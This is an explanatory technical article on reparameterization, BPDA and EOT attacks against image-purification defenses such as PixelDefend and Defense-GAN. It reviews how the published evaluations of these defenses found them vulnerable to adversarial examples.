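# Reparameterization attacks on defenses that cause vanishing or exploding gradients

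## How purifying an image can disable the attacker's gradient

A reparameterization attack is a method for fooling an image classifier that cleans each input before labelling it. Ordinary attacks tend to fail against such a classifier because they need a usable gradient computed back through the cleaning step. The reparameterized attack searches over a different variable, for which a usable gradient exists. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) proposed the method after ordinary attacks had failed on several published defenses.

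An adversarial example is an image x' made by changing an image x slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The size of the change is usually measured as either the largest change to any single pixel value (ℓ∞) or the Euclidean distance between the two images (ℓ2). The attacker's perturbation budget is the largest distance allowed. A common budget is an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels, a change people can barely see.

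In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier and the defense in full, except for random draws made at test time. The standard white-box method, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result back into the budget. It repeats these steps, often hundreds of times. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2017) used PGD to cut an undefended classifier's accuracy from 92% to 0% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with changes of at most 8 levels per pixel.

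One defense puts a purifier g in front of the classifier f, so that the system computes f(g(x)). By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is the classifier's gradient at g(x) multiplied by the derivative of g. If that derivative is zero, enormous or undefined, PGD has no useful gradient to follow, even if f is fragile and many adversarial examples still exist.

### Obfuscated gradients

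Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where gradient attacks fail only because the defense's design makes the gradient useless. They distinguish three kinds.

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defense contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time, such as resizing each image by a random amount, so that a gradient computed for one draw misleads on the next.
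- Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long computations that feed the output of one network evaluation into another, many times over.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" proposes a separate remedy for each of three gradient problems. For shattered gradients, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) substitutes a differentiable approximation on the backward pass. For stochastic gradients, Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages over the random draws. For vanishing or exploding gradients, the remedy is a change of variables, or reparameterization.

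Athalye and colleagues tested their attacks on defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They counted 13 defense papers there, nine of which argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks fully circumvented six of those and partially circumvented the seventh. The other two were forms of adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples.

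The same work lists symptoms that should make an evaluator suspicious. One-step attacks may do better than iterative ones, or attacks without access to the model may do better than white-box attacks. Random sampling may find adversarial examples where gradient search finds none. A larger distortion budget may bring no more successes, or an unlimited one may still leave some images correctly classified. None of these should happen if the gradient gives the attack useful directions, although their absence does not prove that it does.

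### Two purifiers, step by step

Athalye and colleagues classify two of the seven defenses, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, as causing vanishing or exploding gradients. Both try to make a suspicious image more like the images the classifier was trained on.

PixelDefend uses a PixelCNN, a network that takes the pixels of an image in a fixed order and gives a probability for each possible value of the next one. Song and colleagues go through the image row by row, column by column and colour channel by colour channel. At each position the procedure does three things:

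1. It takes the original value x and forms the allowed range from x − ε to x + ε, cut off at 0 and 255. On CIFAR-10, ε was 16.
2. It asks the PixelCNN for the probabilities of all 256 values, given the pixels already purified.
3. It writes in the most probable value within the allowed range.

A 32×32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such positions, so purification is a chain of 3,072 choices, each depending on earlier ones. Each choice is also an argmax, an operation that returns the position of a maximum and not its size. The original pixel affects its own replacement only by setting the ends of the allowed range. If the most probable value lies well inside that range, a small change to the pixel has no effect. At a budget of 8 levels, the CIFAR-10 classifier had 46% accuracy with this purifier and 0% without it. The purifier lowered accuracy on clean images by 7 percentage points.

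*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaces the whole input image x with a similar one produced by a generative adversarial network (GAN). The GAN's generator G turns a short vector z, the latent code, into an image resembling the training data. The defense searches for the code whose image is closest to x by minimising ‖G(z) − x‖². It runs L steps of gradient descent from each of R random starting codes, then passes G(z*) to the classifier, where z* is the best code found. Because the generator was trained only on clean images, it should be unable to reproduce the adversarial part of the input. The paper's white-box tests used L = 200 and R = 10.

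### What unrolling does to the derivative

The obvious attack on either system is unrolling: write the loop out as one very deep network and differentiate through every step. For Defense-GAN the algebra is short enough to do in full. Take a single start, R = 1, and let G'(z) be the Jacobian of the generator, the matrix of derivatives of its pixels with respect to the entries of z. A descent step of size η is

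z_{k+1} = z_k − 2η G'(z_k)ᵀ (G(z_k) − x).

(The appendix of *Defense-GAN* prints the step with a plus sign, but descent needs a minus.) Now let J_k = dz_k/dx, the sensitivity of the code after k steps to the input image. The image x affects the right-hand side in two ways. It acts through z_k, which contributes (I − ηH_k) J_k, where H_k is the matrix of second derivatives of the inner loss in z. It also appears directly, which contributes 2ηG'(z_k)ᵀ. So

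J_{k+1} = (I − ηH_k) J_k + 2η G'(z_k)ᵀ, with J_0 = 0,

since the random starting code does not depend on the image. This is one case of a recursion that Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, state for unrolled loops in general: multiply the old derivative by a matrix, then add a direct term. After L steps, the contribution from the start of the search has passed through a product of nearly L matrices of the form I − ηH.

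The gradient can explode when the inner loss curves downwards. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, each step multiplies the derivative by 1 − ηh, which is larger than 1 when h is negative. A factor of 1.1 at each of 200 steps multiplies the derivative by 1.1^200, or about 1.9 × 10^8. A real search would rarely meet downward curvature at every step, but fifty steps with this factor are enough to multiply the derivative by more than 100. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) derived the same kind of product for learning an optimizer's step size in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*. They saw gradients grow exponentially with the number of steps across a variety of settings.

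**Vanishing.** Suppose instead that the loop uses x only as its starting state. The direct term disappears, leaving only the product. If the loop contracts, pulling nearby starting points together by a factor of 0.9 per step, the derivative after 200 steps is 0.9^200, or about 7 × 10^−10, of its original size. Some purifiers have this form. They start from the image and take noisy steps towards images that an energy-based model, a network that scores images by plausibility, rates as more plausible. But the derivative shrinks this way only if the loop contracts, and a long loop need not contract. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) computed exact gradients through the whole of one such purifier and used them to reduce its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 6%, which would not have been possible if the gradient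 had vanished.

Defense-GAN is not of this form either, though accounts of its "vanishing gradient" tend to omit the difference. The image x enters at every step of the search, so each step adds a new term 2ηG'(z_k)ᵀ to the derivative. If the search settles into one stable minimum, the early terms fade but the late ones do not. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the derivative of a contracting loop converges to the true derivative of its solution. Here, setting J_{k+1} = J_k gives J = 2H⁻¹G'ᵀ, which is generally not zero. When the reconstruction is nearly perfect, a change to x that the generator can imitate passes through to G(z*) at full strength, while a change at right angles to all such changes is lost.

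That second half is close to an explanation in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*. Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022) argue there that the derivative of the reconstruction should be very small almost everywhere, because many different inputs share the same closest generated image. Many inputs do share a closest image, but the conclusion is too strong because those inputs differ from one another only in directions the generator cannot follow. When x moves in a direction the generator can follow, the closest image moves too.

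A more likely problem is that the search does not have one stable minimum. Samangouei and colleagues report that one of their classifiers got only 70% of clean handwritten digits right with a single random start (and L = 100), but 98% with ten starts. Different starts evidently end in different places. A tiny change to x can then make the reconstruction jump, either by tipping the search into another minimum or by changing which of the ten results is best. In a toy problem with two minima, Metz and colleagues found that more unrolled steps made the final loss less smooth, with near-discontinuities and very large gradients where the search switched from one minimum to the other. A gradient taken at such a place may be accurate and still be useless to an optimizer. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) make this point about iterated systems generally in *Gradients are Not All You Need*.

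Stopping after a fixed number of steps also causes a subtler problem. The derivative can get worse before it gets better, even while the search steadily converges, and a search cut off at step L may stop before the derivative recovers. This is the "curse" in the title of the paper by Mehmood and colleagues. The algebra does not show which of these effects mattered most in Defense-GAN.

### The defenders' own attacks

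Both teams knew that someone would try to differentiate through the purifier, and both tried it themselves.

Song and colleagues unrolled PixelDefend to make it differentiable and ran an iterative attack, essentially PGD, on the purifier and classifier together. The attack took about 10 hours to process 100 images on one graphics card and returned images identical to the originals, which the team attributed to vanishing gradients. Because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, a pixel moves by a full step however small its gradient is, so an image that does not change at all suggests a computed gradient of exactly zero. This could easily happen in a chain as long as PixelDefend's. A signal that lost a tenth of its size at each of 3,072 steps would end up near 10^−141, far below the smallest number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent. The team treated the failed attack as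 one of three pieces of evidence that adversarial examples for the combined system are hard to find, though they invited others to attack it. The evidence is weak, because an attack that returns its input unchanged has not searched for adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues later defeated PixelDefend with BPDA.

Defense-GAN's reported results were better still. Samangouei and colleagues tested it on the MNIST handwritten digits with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises the size of the perturbation plus a weighted penalty for failing to fool the classifier. Without a defense, their classifier A was 99.7% accurate on clean images and 14.1% accurate under attack. Defense-GAN raised its accuracy under attack to 98.9%, even though they gave the attacker the random starting codes. They credited the loop, since an attacker has to carry the gradient back through all L steps, and reported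 that under a one-step attack the same classifier scored 94.7% with L = 25 and 98.8% with L = 200. Part of that gain probably has nothing to do with attacks, because a longer search also reconstructs clean digits better. Over the same range of L, another of their classifiers rose from 92.7% to 98.6% accuracy on clean digits.

Athalye and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the Carlini-Wagner results. That attack had no distance limit, and an attacker without one can turn a 3 into a 7, so a working attack should succeed every time. But it fooled the most vulnerable model on only 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%, which points to broken gradients rather than a successful defense. The attack also ran for only 100 iterations, while Athalye and colleagues ran their own attacks for 100 to 10,000, as needed to converge.

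The tables in *Defense-GAN* contain a second warning sign: the attacker did worse with more knowledge of the system, which should never happen. Under a one-step attack with a budget of 0.3, classifier A kept 98.8% accuracy when the attacker knew everything about the system. When the attacker could only query the system for labels and had to build the attack on a substitute network, accuracy fell to 93.1% with one substitute and 91.4% with another.

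## The change of variables, and how it differs from BPDA and EOT

Reparameterization takes the purifier out of the attacker's gradient computation altogether. Athalye and colleagues describe it in a few lines. Write the input as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function that satisfies

g(h(z)) = h(z) for all z.

The fixed-point condition is that the purifier g returns every image produced by h unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z). For these images f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), so the defended system gives the same output as the classifier f alone. The attacker can therefore search over z using the gradient of f(h(z)), without differentiating through g. By the chain rule, that gradient is h'(z)ᵀ ∇f(h(z)), where h'(z) is the matrix of derivatives of h and ∇f is the gradient of whatever loss the attacker computes from the classifier's output. Computing it takes one backward pass through f and one through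 h, however many steps the purifier runs.

Some purifiers are projections, which move an input to the nearest image in some set and leave images already in the set unchanged. The natural choice of h is then a function that produces images in the set. Defense-GAN aims to project onto the range of its generator, the set of all images G(z), so the obvious candidate is h = G.

In practice the attacker minimises something like

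‖h(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(f(h(z))),

where x is now the given clean image, ℓ is small when the classifier gives a wrong label, and c sets how much fooling the classifier counts against staying close to x. The attacker then submits the resulting image h(z) to the real system, purifier included.

### What h has to satisfy

Because h is differentiable, the attack can compute gradients through it, and the fixed-point condition ensures that any h(z) that fools f also fools the defended system. Without the fixed-point condition, the attack can fail. For example, the identity function h(z) = z is differentiable, but searching with it only attacks the undefended classifier, and the purifier may undo the result.

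If the attacker has a perturbation budget, h must also be able to produce images close to the given x. The first two conditions don't ensure this, since a constant function that returns one clean image satisfies both, provided that g leaves that image unchanged, and is useless to the attacker. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) make the same point about generators in *The Robust Manifold Defense*. A free search over latent codes may well find images that confuse the classifier, but nothing guarantees that they lie near any real image, so the attacker has to add that constraint.

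An attacker doesn't need this to hold for all z, though. Only the final image has to fool the system, and it will still do so if g changes it slightly, as long as the label stays wrong. The attacker can check this directly by running the purifier, which is easy even when differentiating it is hard.

*Invert and Defend* (2019) relies on an approximate version of the condition. Its defense replaces Defense-GAN's search with a trained encoder I, which maps an image to a latent code in one pass. The purifier is then g(x) = G(I(x)), and the paper reports that it returns generated images almost unchanged. The paper presents its attack as reparameterization, but the attack uses the gradient of f(G(I(x))) with respect to x, which is ordinary differentiation through the purifier. This works here because the encoder has no long loop.

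### An example on a circle

Let the "images" be points in the plane, and let g rescale each point to lie on the unit circle. Let h(t) = (cos t, sin t), which is already on the circle, so g(h(t)) = h(t). This g has a simple formula and a usable derivative, so suppose that the defender instead computes it with a long loop that makes the gradient vanish or explode. Let the classifier f label a point by whether its height is above 0.5, which the circle reaches at t = 30 degrees.

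The given image x is on the circle at 20 degrees. The attacker increases t until the label changes, just past 30 degrees. The straight-line distance from x to that point is 2 sin 5° = 0.1743.

The attacker can also submit points off the circle. The purifier sends every point on the ray at 30 degrees to the same place, and the nearest point on that ray is sin 10° = 0.1736 from x, slightly inside the circle. Searching only the circle is therefore sufficient, but the point it finds is 0.4% farther from x than necessary.

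The waste grows if x lies off the circle. If x moves out to 1.3 from the centre, still at 20 degrees, the nearest point that g sends across the boundary is 0.226 away, but the nearest such point on the circle is 0.360 away. With a budget of 0.25, adversarial examples exist, but the search over t cannot find any because every point of the circle is at least 0.3 from x. Real photographs also generally lie outside a generator's range, so a poor generator weakens the attack.

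If g is an exact nearest-point projection, the triangle inequality limits how much an attacker can lose this way. Let d be the distance from x to g(x), and let x' be an adversarial example at distance ε from x. Because g(x') is the nearest allowed image to x', it is no farther from x' than g(x) is, which is at most ε + d. So g(x') is at most 2ε + d from x. It is also a fixed point with the same wrong label, so it is an adversarial example that a search over z could find if h covers the whole set of allowed images. But g(x') may be more than ε from x, so a failed search within distance ε does not prove that the system is robust at ε.

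If the purifier is imperfect and returns a point up to 2 degrees away from where it should, a point just past 30 degrees can come back at 28 or 29 degrees with its correct label restored. To guarantee a wrong label, the attacker must aim past 32 degrees, at a distance of 2 sin 6° = 0.209, about a fifth farther than before. The gradient of f(h(t)) doesn't reflect the purifier's error, because g no longer appears in the computation. If the attacker stops as soon as f(h(t)) gives the wrong label, the real system will often still give the right one.

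### BPDA: the real system with an approximate gradient

BPDA keeps the search over x and changes only the derivative. The attacker chooses a differentiable stand-in s with s(x) ≈ g(x), runs the real g and f, and then estimates the gradient as

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ s'(x)ᵀ ∇f(g(x)).

(Athalye and colleagues write h for this stand-in as well as for the change of variables, which invites confusion, since one maps images to images and the other maps z to images.)

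The simplest stand-in is the identity, s(x) = x, whose derivative is 1. The estimate is then the classifier's gradient at the purified image, applied to the unpurified one. This is reasonable if the purifier makes only small changes. Other defenses need a different stand-in. Thermometer encoding, for instance, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros by comparing it with a series of thresholds, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues replaced each hard threshold with a gradual ramp on the backward pass. Their attack cut the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a classifier without adversarial training to 0%, compared with 50% under the defenders' own attack.

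On the circle, the classifier's gradient points straight up because f depends only on height. The true gradient of f(g(x)) at x points along the circle, 20 degrees away from vertical. A step straight up therefore helps, though it isn't the best step, and an attacker who keeps going up crosses the 30-degree ray after a distance of 0.201.

With a budget of 0.18, the error matters. BPDA with the identity settles at the point directly above x, which g maps to 29.05 degrees, and the label stays correct. The reparameterized search can reach 30.3 degrees within the same budget, which changes the label. If the purifier is off by 2 degrees, BPDA may do better, because it runs the real purifier at every step. The attacker can then see that the label has not changed and keep searching if the budget allows.

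BPDA differs from ignoring the defense because it still runs the purifier on the forward pass. If the attacker used the identity on both passes, the search would stop at height 0.5, only 0.158 from x, where the classifier alone gives the wrong label. The purifier would then send that point to 28 degrees, and the system would label it correctly.

### EOT: averaging over randomness

EOT is for defenses that apply a random transformation t to each input. It follows the gradient of the average over draws:

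∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)).

The attacker draws k transformations, computes the gradient for each, averages them, takes a step and draws again.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, devised the method for physical objects, which a camera may view from any side and in any light. They 3D-printed a toy turtle with a pattern optimised over random poses, lighting and camera noise. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, an image classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. They also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. The same is true on the circle, where an image that must survive errors of up to 2 degrees has to move farther.

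An attack on a randomized defense is more effective if it keeps drawing new random transformations than if it reuses a small fixed set. One defense in the 2018 study resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had tested it with an attack optimised over a small fixed set of resizing patterns. The defense kept 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack had overfitted to those patterns. When they sampled from the full range of transformations, accuracy fell to 0% at a budget of 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

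EOT assumes that each draw has a usable gradient, and averaging useless gradients does not produce a useful one. For a purifier that is both random and hard to differentiate, the attacker can combine EOT with BPDA by running the real purifier k times, taking the classifier's gradient at each purified image, and averaging the gradients. Xiao and Zheng (2019) did this with 500 draws in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* to test their own randomised purifier.

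EOT also combines with reparameterization, and there it can make up for a purifier that meets the fixed-point condition only roughly. Jalal and colleagues searched for a latent code z that maximises

E[ℓ(f(G(z) + σ τ/‖τ‖))], with G(z) within the budget of x.

Here τ is random noise, σ sets its length, and ℓ measures how strongly the classifier favors a wrong label. The attack averaged over 100 noise draws at each step. Defense-GAN may recover a code close to z but not exactly z. The noise approximates that error, so the attack does not have to run or differentiate the purifier's loop. Suppose the error on the circle is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and +2 degrees. An image at 30 degrees then fools the system half the time, one at 31 degrees three-quarters of the time, and one at 32 degrees essentially always. Averaging therefore pushes the search past 30 degrees, provided that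 the attacker has guessed the size of the error about right.

### The three methods side by side

| | Reparameterization | BPDA | EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Gradients that vanish or explode in a long loop | A purifier whose derivative is missing, wrong or useless | Randomness at test time |
| Forward pass | f(h(z)), without the purifier | The real f(g(x)) | The real system, under k random draws |
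| Backward pass | True derivatives of f and h | True derivative of f, with the derivative of s in place of that of g | True derivative for each draw, then the average |
| Gradient | Exact, but of the substitute f(h(z)) | Approximate, but of the real f(g(x)) | A sampling estimate for the real system's average output |
| Condition for success | g(h(z)) = h(z), and h reaches images near x | s resembles g closely enough for the steps to help | Each draw has a useful gradient, and k is large enough |
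| Typical failure | The purifier moves h(z) and restores the correct label | The stand-in's errors build up and mislead the search | Too few draws, or an attack that fits only the draws it used |

The main contrast, between the first two columns, is that BPDA approximates the gradient of the real system, while reparameterization computes the exact gradient of a substitute that matches the real system only where the fixed-point condition holds. When BPDA fails, the attacker usually finds no adversarial example, but a failed reparameterization can look like a success until someone runs the purifier.

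BPDA is also an option against defenses that contain long loops, and Athalye and colleagues used it against one. They introduced BPDA for shattered gradients, but they note that it can provide a more useful gradient even for a network that is already differentiable.

### How BPDA defeated PixelDefend

The identity function is a good stand-in for PixelDefend because PixelDefend can change each colour value by at most 16 levels, which keeps every output fairly close to the input. Athalye and colleagues ran the real purifier on the forward pass and treated it as the identity on the backward pass, so they didn't have to differentiate through its long chain of choices.

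The attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95% on clean images to 9% at a budget of 0.031 per pixel. Song and colleagues had reported 46% at that budget. The attackers tested only 500 randomly chosen images because they had limited computing power, and they used PixelCNN++, a later version of the generative model, because a trained copy was available. Neither choice is likely to explain much of the gap between 46% and 9%. With 500 images, the sampling error on a figure of 9% is only two or three percentage points.

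Song and colleagues reported up to 70% accuracy at this budget when they combined PixelDefend with a simple form of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues used a more demanding form of adversarial training, which gives 47% accuracy by itself, and found that adding PixelDefend did not make the classifier more robust.

They also report that replacing the purifier on both passes was "completely ineffective" against PixelDefend. If the replacement is the identity, this means attacking the bare classifier and hoping that the result survives purification. "Completely" may be a little strong, because Song and colleagues appear to have attacked the bare classifier to get their 46% accuracy, down from 85% on clean images. But using the real purifier on the forward pass lowers accuracy much further, to 9%.

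Many later texts nevertheless credit reparameterization with breaking PixelDefend. Xiao and Zheng, for example, write that defenses based on vanishing and exploding gradients were vulnerable to reparameterization, and cite PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, although their results table correctly lists BPDA as the best attack on PixelDefend. Elsewhere they describe reparameterization as another BPDA strategy, which further confuses the two methods. The mistake is easy to make because the 2018 paper discusses PixelDefend under vanishing and exploding gradients, the problem that reparameterization is meant to solve.

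Reparameterization in its exact form could not have worked on PixelDefend. The purifier writes a whole number from 0 to 255 into every position, so it has only finitely many possible outputs. If g(h(z)) = h(z) for all z, then every h(z) must be one of those outputs. Because h is differentiable, it cannot jump from one output to another, so it would have to be constant as z varied continuously.

Applying PixelDefend to its own output can change that output again. Suppose a colour value starts at 100 and the PixelCNN's probabilities rise steadily to a peak at 130. The first purification can raise the value no higher than 116, but a second can then raise it to 130. So PixelDefend is not strictly a projection, although papers often describe it as one.

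## Defense-GAN: an attack that worked in theory, and the one that worked in practice

In theory, Defense-GAN is an ideal target for reparameterization, with its generator G as the function h. Athalye and colleagues tried this on the MNIST digits. Their attack always succeeded against an idealised Defense-GAN but failed against the real one. They had partial success with BPDA, and in 2019 another group broke the defense by returning to the search over z and adding noise.

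### Evaluation A: a perfect projector

Athalye and colleagues used the defenders' code to train a generator, and they trained a classifier that got 99.3% of clean digits right. For each digit x, their attack, Evaluation A, minimises the objective given earlier with h = G. This objective is the squared distance from x plus a penalty for failing to fool the classifier. The search starts from the generator input whose image is nearest to x and runs for 50,000 steps. Because each step differentiates through G only once, the search takes less than a minute per image.

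The attack succeeded on every image with a mean normalised distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the same classifier without a defense. These figures are ℓ2 distances divided by 784, the number of pixels in a 28×28 image, so they correspond to distances of about 2.1 and 1.45. Even a perfect Defense-GAN would therefore increase the distortion an attacker needs by only about 46%. Part of that increase is probably due to the generator's limits, since the search can submit only generated images, and even the one nearest to a real digit is some distance from it.

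Adversarial examples of this kind are hard for a defender to avoid. A GAN usually draws its codes from a single Gaussian, whose support is connected, and G is continuous, so the generated images also form a connected set. Somewhere along any path through that set from a generated 3 to a generated 7, the classifier's label changes. In a related result, Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) prove in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* that if the codes come from fewer Gaussians than the data has separate pieces, a continuous generator must produce some points that are unlikely under the true data distribution. These arguments don't establish how close such images lie to real digits, but Evaluation A found them close by.

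### Why the real system restored the digits

When Athalye and colleagues gave these images to the actual Defense-GAN, the attack failed. The purifier can return a different generated image from the one it received. They write that it moves the images off the generator's range, but strictly speaking it can't, because everything it returns is G(z) for some z.

The code z that produced the adversarial image would reproduce it perfectly, but Defense-GAN starts its search from random codes and may settle on a different one. The images in Evaluation A were also easy to restore, because an attack that minimises distance tends to stop soon after the label changes, as in the circle example.

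Jang and colleagues show how large such errors can be on toy data. They moved points a distance of 0.2 off the curves they belonged to, then tried to put them back by searching over latent codes. With an ordinary generator, the results landed between 0.65 and 1.52 from the correct points on average. Some searches started near the wrong curve and stayed there, while others ended in the regions between classes. Training the generator with a separate Gaussian for each class cut the average errors to between 0.15 and 0.44. Because the experiments used two-dimensional data and a different type of generator, they illustrate the problem but don't measure it in Defense-GAN.

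### Evaluation B: BPDA on the real system

For Evaluation B, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in, the same attack that had defeated PixelDefend, and added a penalty on ℓ2 distance. The attack reduced accuracy to 55%, and the largest normalised distortion among the successful attacks was 0.0051. Defense-GAN is the only one of the seven defenses that they count as only partially circumvented.

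The identity is probably a poor approximation of Defense-GAN, which, unlike PixelDefend, has no limit on how far it can change a pixel. The identity also preserves changes that the generator can't reproduce, so much of each BPDA step may go into pixel changes that Defense-GAN removes.

The budget is also much larger than the normalised distortion of 0.0051 suggests. That figure corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of 0.0051 × 784, or about 4.0. With that budget, an attacker could change every pixel by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 28 times the normalised figure. The attacker could instead turn 16 black pixels white, enough to draw a short stroke.

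Other work on MNIST uses much smaller distances. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) set their ℓ2 threshold at 1.5, where their attacks left an ordinary network with 8% accuracy. They also built a more robust classifier, for which the median adversarial example was at a distance of 2.3, and report that many of these images looked to people like something between two digits. At 4.0, even a classifier that saw digits as people do would probably make mistakes. But the defenders themselves tested changes of 0.3 to every pixel, which can add up to an ℓ2 distance of 8.4, so a budget of 4.0 is fair to Defense-GAN's own claims even though it is generous to the attacker.

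### The 2019 attack: search over z, with noise

Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, posed a full break of Defense-GAN as an open challenge in a conference talk that year. Jalal and colleagues met the challenge in the 2019 version of their paper by returning to h = G, this time with the noise-averaged objective described earlier.

The averaged quantity, M, is the classifier's highest score for any wrong label minus its score for the right one, so it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Only G(z) has to stay within the budget, ‖G(z) − x‖/784 ≤ 0.0051, and the attacker submits G(z) without the noise.

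A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the distance limit into a penalty whose weight adjusts itself:

max over z, min over λ ≥ 0: E[M(G(z) + σ τ/‖τ‖)] + λ (0.0051 − ‖G(z) − x‖/784).

Here σ τ/‖τ‖ is the noise, a random step of length σ. If the image is too far from x, the last bracket is negative. Minimising over λ then makes λ larger, and the growing penalty pulls the image back. If the image is within the budget, λ shrinks and the search can concentrate on the wrong label. The paper's Algorithm 1 does this by alternating small steps:

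1. Find the code z* whose image is nearest to x. Set z = z* and λ = 1,000.
2. Draw 100 noise vectors, add each to G(z), and sum the 100 values of M.
3. Move z uphill on the whole expression and λ downhill.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of steps, then run the whole search again several times from z*. Submit the image from the run with the largest average M.

All the runs begin at the same code, so they differ only in the noise they draw. (The paper's appendix gives the starting λ as −1,000, which under the formula above would reward leaving the budget. The code probably uses the opposite sign.)

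This attack is reparameterization because it searches over z, and EOT because it averages over random draws. Ordinary EOT samples the defense's own randomness, but this attack samples Gaussian noise as a guess at the purifier's error. The guess is crude because Defense-GAN always outputs a generated image, so its errors lie along the generator's range. Gaussian noise is spread equally over all 784 pixel directions, and the generator can't vary its output in most of them.

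It worked anyway. Jalal and colleagues tested two versions of the defense on all 10,000 MNIST test images:

| | 2018 attackers' settings | Defense-GAN's original settings |
|---|---|---|
| Search steps per start | 20,000 | 200 |
| Random starts | 20 | 10 |
| Noise length σ | 0.5 | 1 to 3.5, searched for each image |
| Accuracy under attack | 3% | 5% |

Testing the original settings was important because a 20,000-step search is a different defense. Samangouei and colleagues had warned that too many steps allow the generator to reproduce some of the adversarial noise, and in their black-box tests accuracy under attack fell when the search ran past a certain length. With only 200 steps, the reconstruction varies a lot between runs, which is why Jalal and colleagues tried larger values of σ. A more exact purifier makes the reparameterized attack easier because it comes closer to satisfying the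 fixed-point condition. Making the purifier less exact hinders the attack but also damages more clean digits.

The distortion limit is no higher than in Evaluation B. Jalal and colleagues took 0.0051 to be the average distortion in the 2018 attack and used it as their maximum, but Athalye and colleagues describe it as the maximum for successful attacks.

Evaluation A searched for the smallest change that would fool the classifier, and its images ended up an average of about 2.1 from the originals. The 2019 attack could move an image as far as 4.0, well past the point where the label changes. The extra distance alone should make an image harder to restore. Jalal and colleagues also report no run without noise, so their results don't show how much the averaging contributed.

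The 5% figure may also be partly due to luck. By trying six values of σ, the attacker gets up to six chances per image against a purifier with random starts. If each attempt fooled the system half the time, at least one of six would succeed 98% of the time. A stricter test would choose one image and run the purifier on it repeatedly, as Athalye and colleagues did for a different randomised defense. Even so, an accuracy of 5% undermines most of the original claim.

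### The overpowered attack and the Robust Manifold Defense

The same paper contains a more general attack, which its authors call "overpowered" because it doesn't have to start from a real image. The attacker chooses two codes, z and z', whose images are close together but get very different outputs from the classifier:

maximise L(f(G(z)), f(G(z'))), subject to ‖G(z) − G(z')‖ ≤ 2η + ε,

where L measures how much the two outputs differ.

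The limit comes from the triangle inequality. Suppose a defense like Defense-GAN also rejects any input more than η from its reconstruction, and that it accepts both a real image x and an altered image x' at most ε away. Their reconstructions, G(z) and G(z'), are then at most 2η + ε apart. Every successful attack on the defense therefore gives a pair of codes, z and z', whose reconstructions are within this limit. If the output differs little between the codes in every such pair, no attack can change it much, however badly the defense's search performs.

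The reverse doesn't hold, since a pair that fools the classifier may be nowhere near a real image. A failed search doesn't prove safety either, because gradient methods may miss the worst pair. If the generated images form one connected set, some pair of almost identical images must always receive different labels. At best, the classifier can change its confidence gradually, so that its outputs for the two images are nearly the same.

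Jalal and colleagues write that the overpowered attack reduces the accuracy of this kind of defense to 0%. The attack did less well in their experiment with photographs of celebrities, where they looked for pairs of similar generated faces that a gender classifier labeled differently. Of the pairs within the distance limit, 57% fooled the classifier, but none fooled the full system with its purifier. They blame the imperfect projection, which had also made Evaluation A fail. The 0% figure presumably assumes a perfect projector.

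Their Robust Manifold Defense uses the attack for adversarial training instead. In its ideal form, training minimises a weighted sum of the classifier's ordinary error and the largest difference in its outputs that the overpowered attack can find. In practice, for MNIST, they began with a classifier trained against PGD at an ℓ2 distance of 1.5. They found 50 overpowered pairs, took a single gradient step to make the classifier's outputs on each pair more alike, and ran five more passes of PGD training. They repeated this about ten times. The defense uses no purifier at test time, so PGD can differentiate through the classifier directly.

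The table gives their accuracies under PGD. TRADES is another adversarial-training method, and had the best earlier result that they cite.

| ℓ2 distance and PGD steps | PGD training | TRADES | Robust Manifold Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 40 steps | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| 1.5, 100 steps | 89.87% | 91.82% | 96.25% |
| 2.5, 40 steps | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |
| 2.5, 100 steps | 75.90% | 68.86% | 95.16% |

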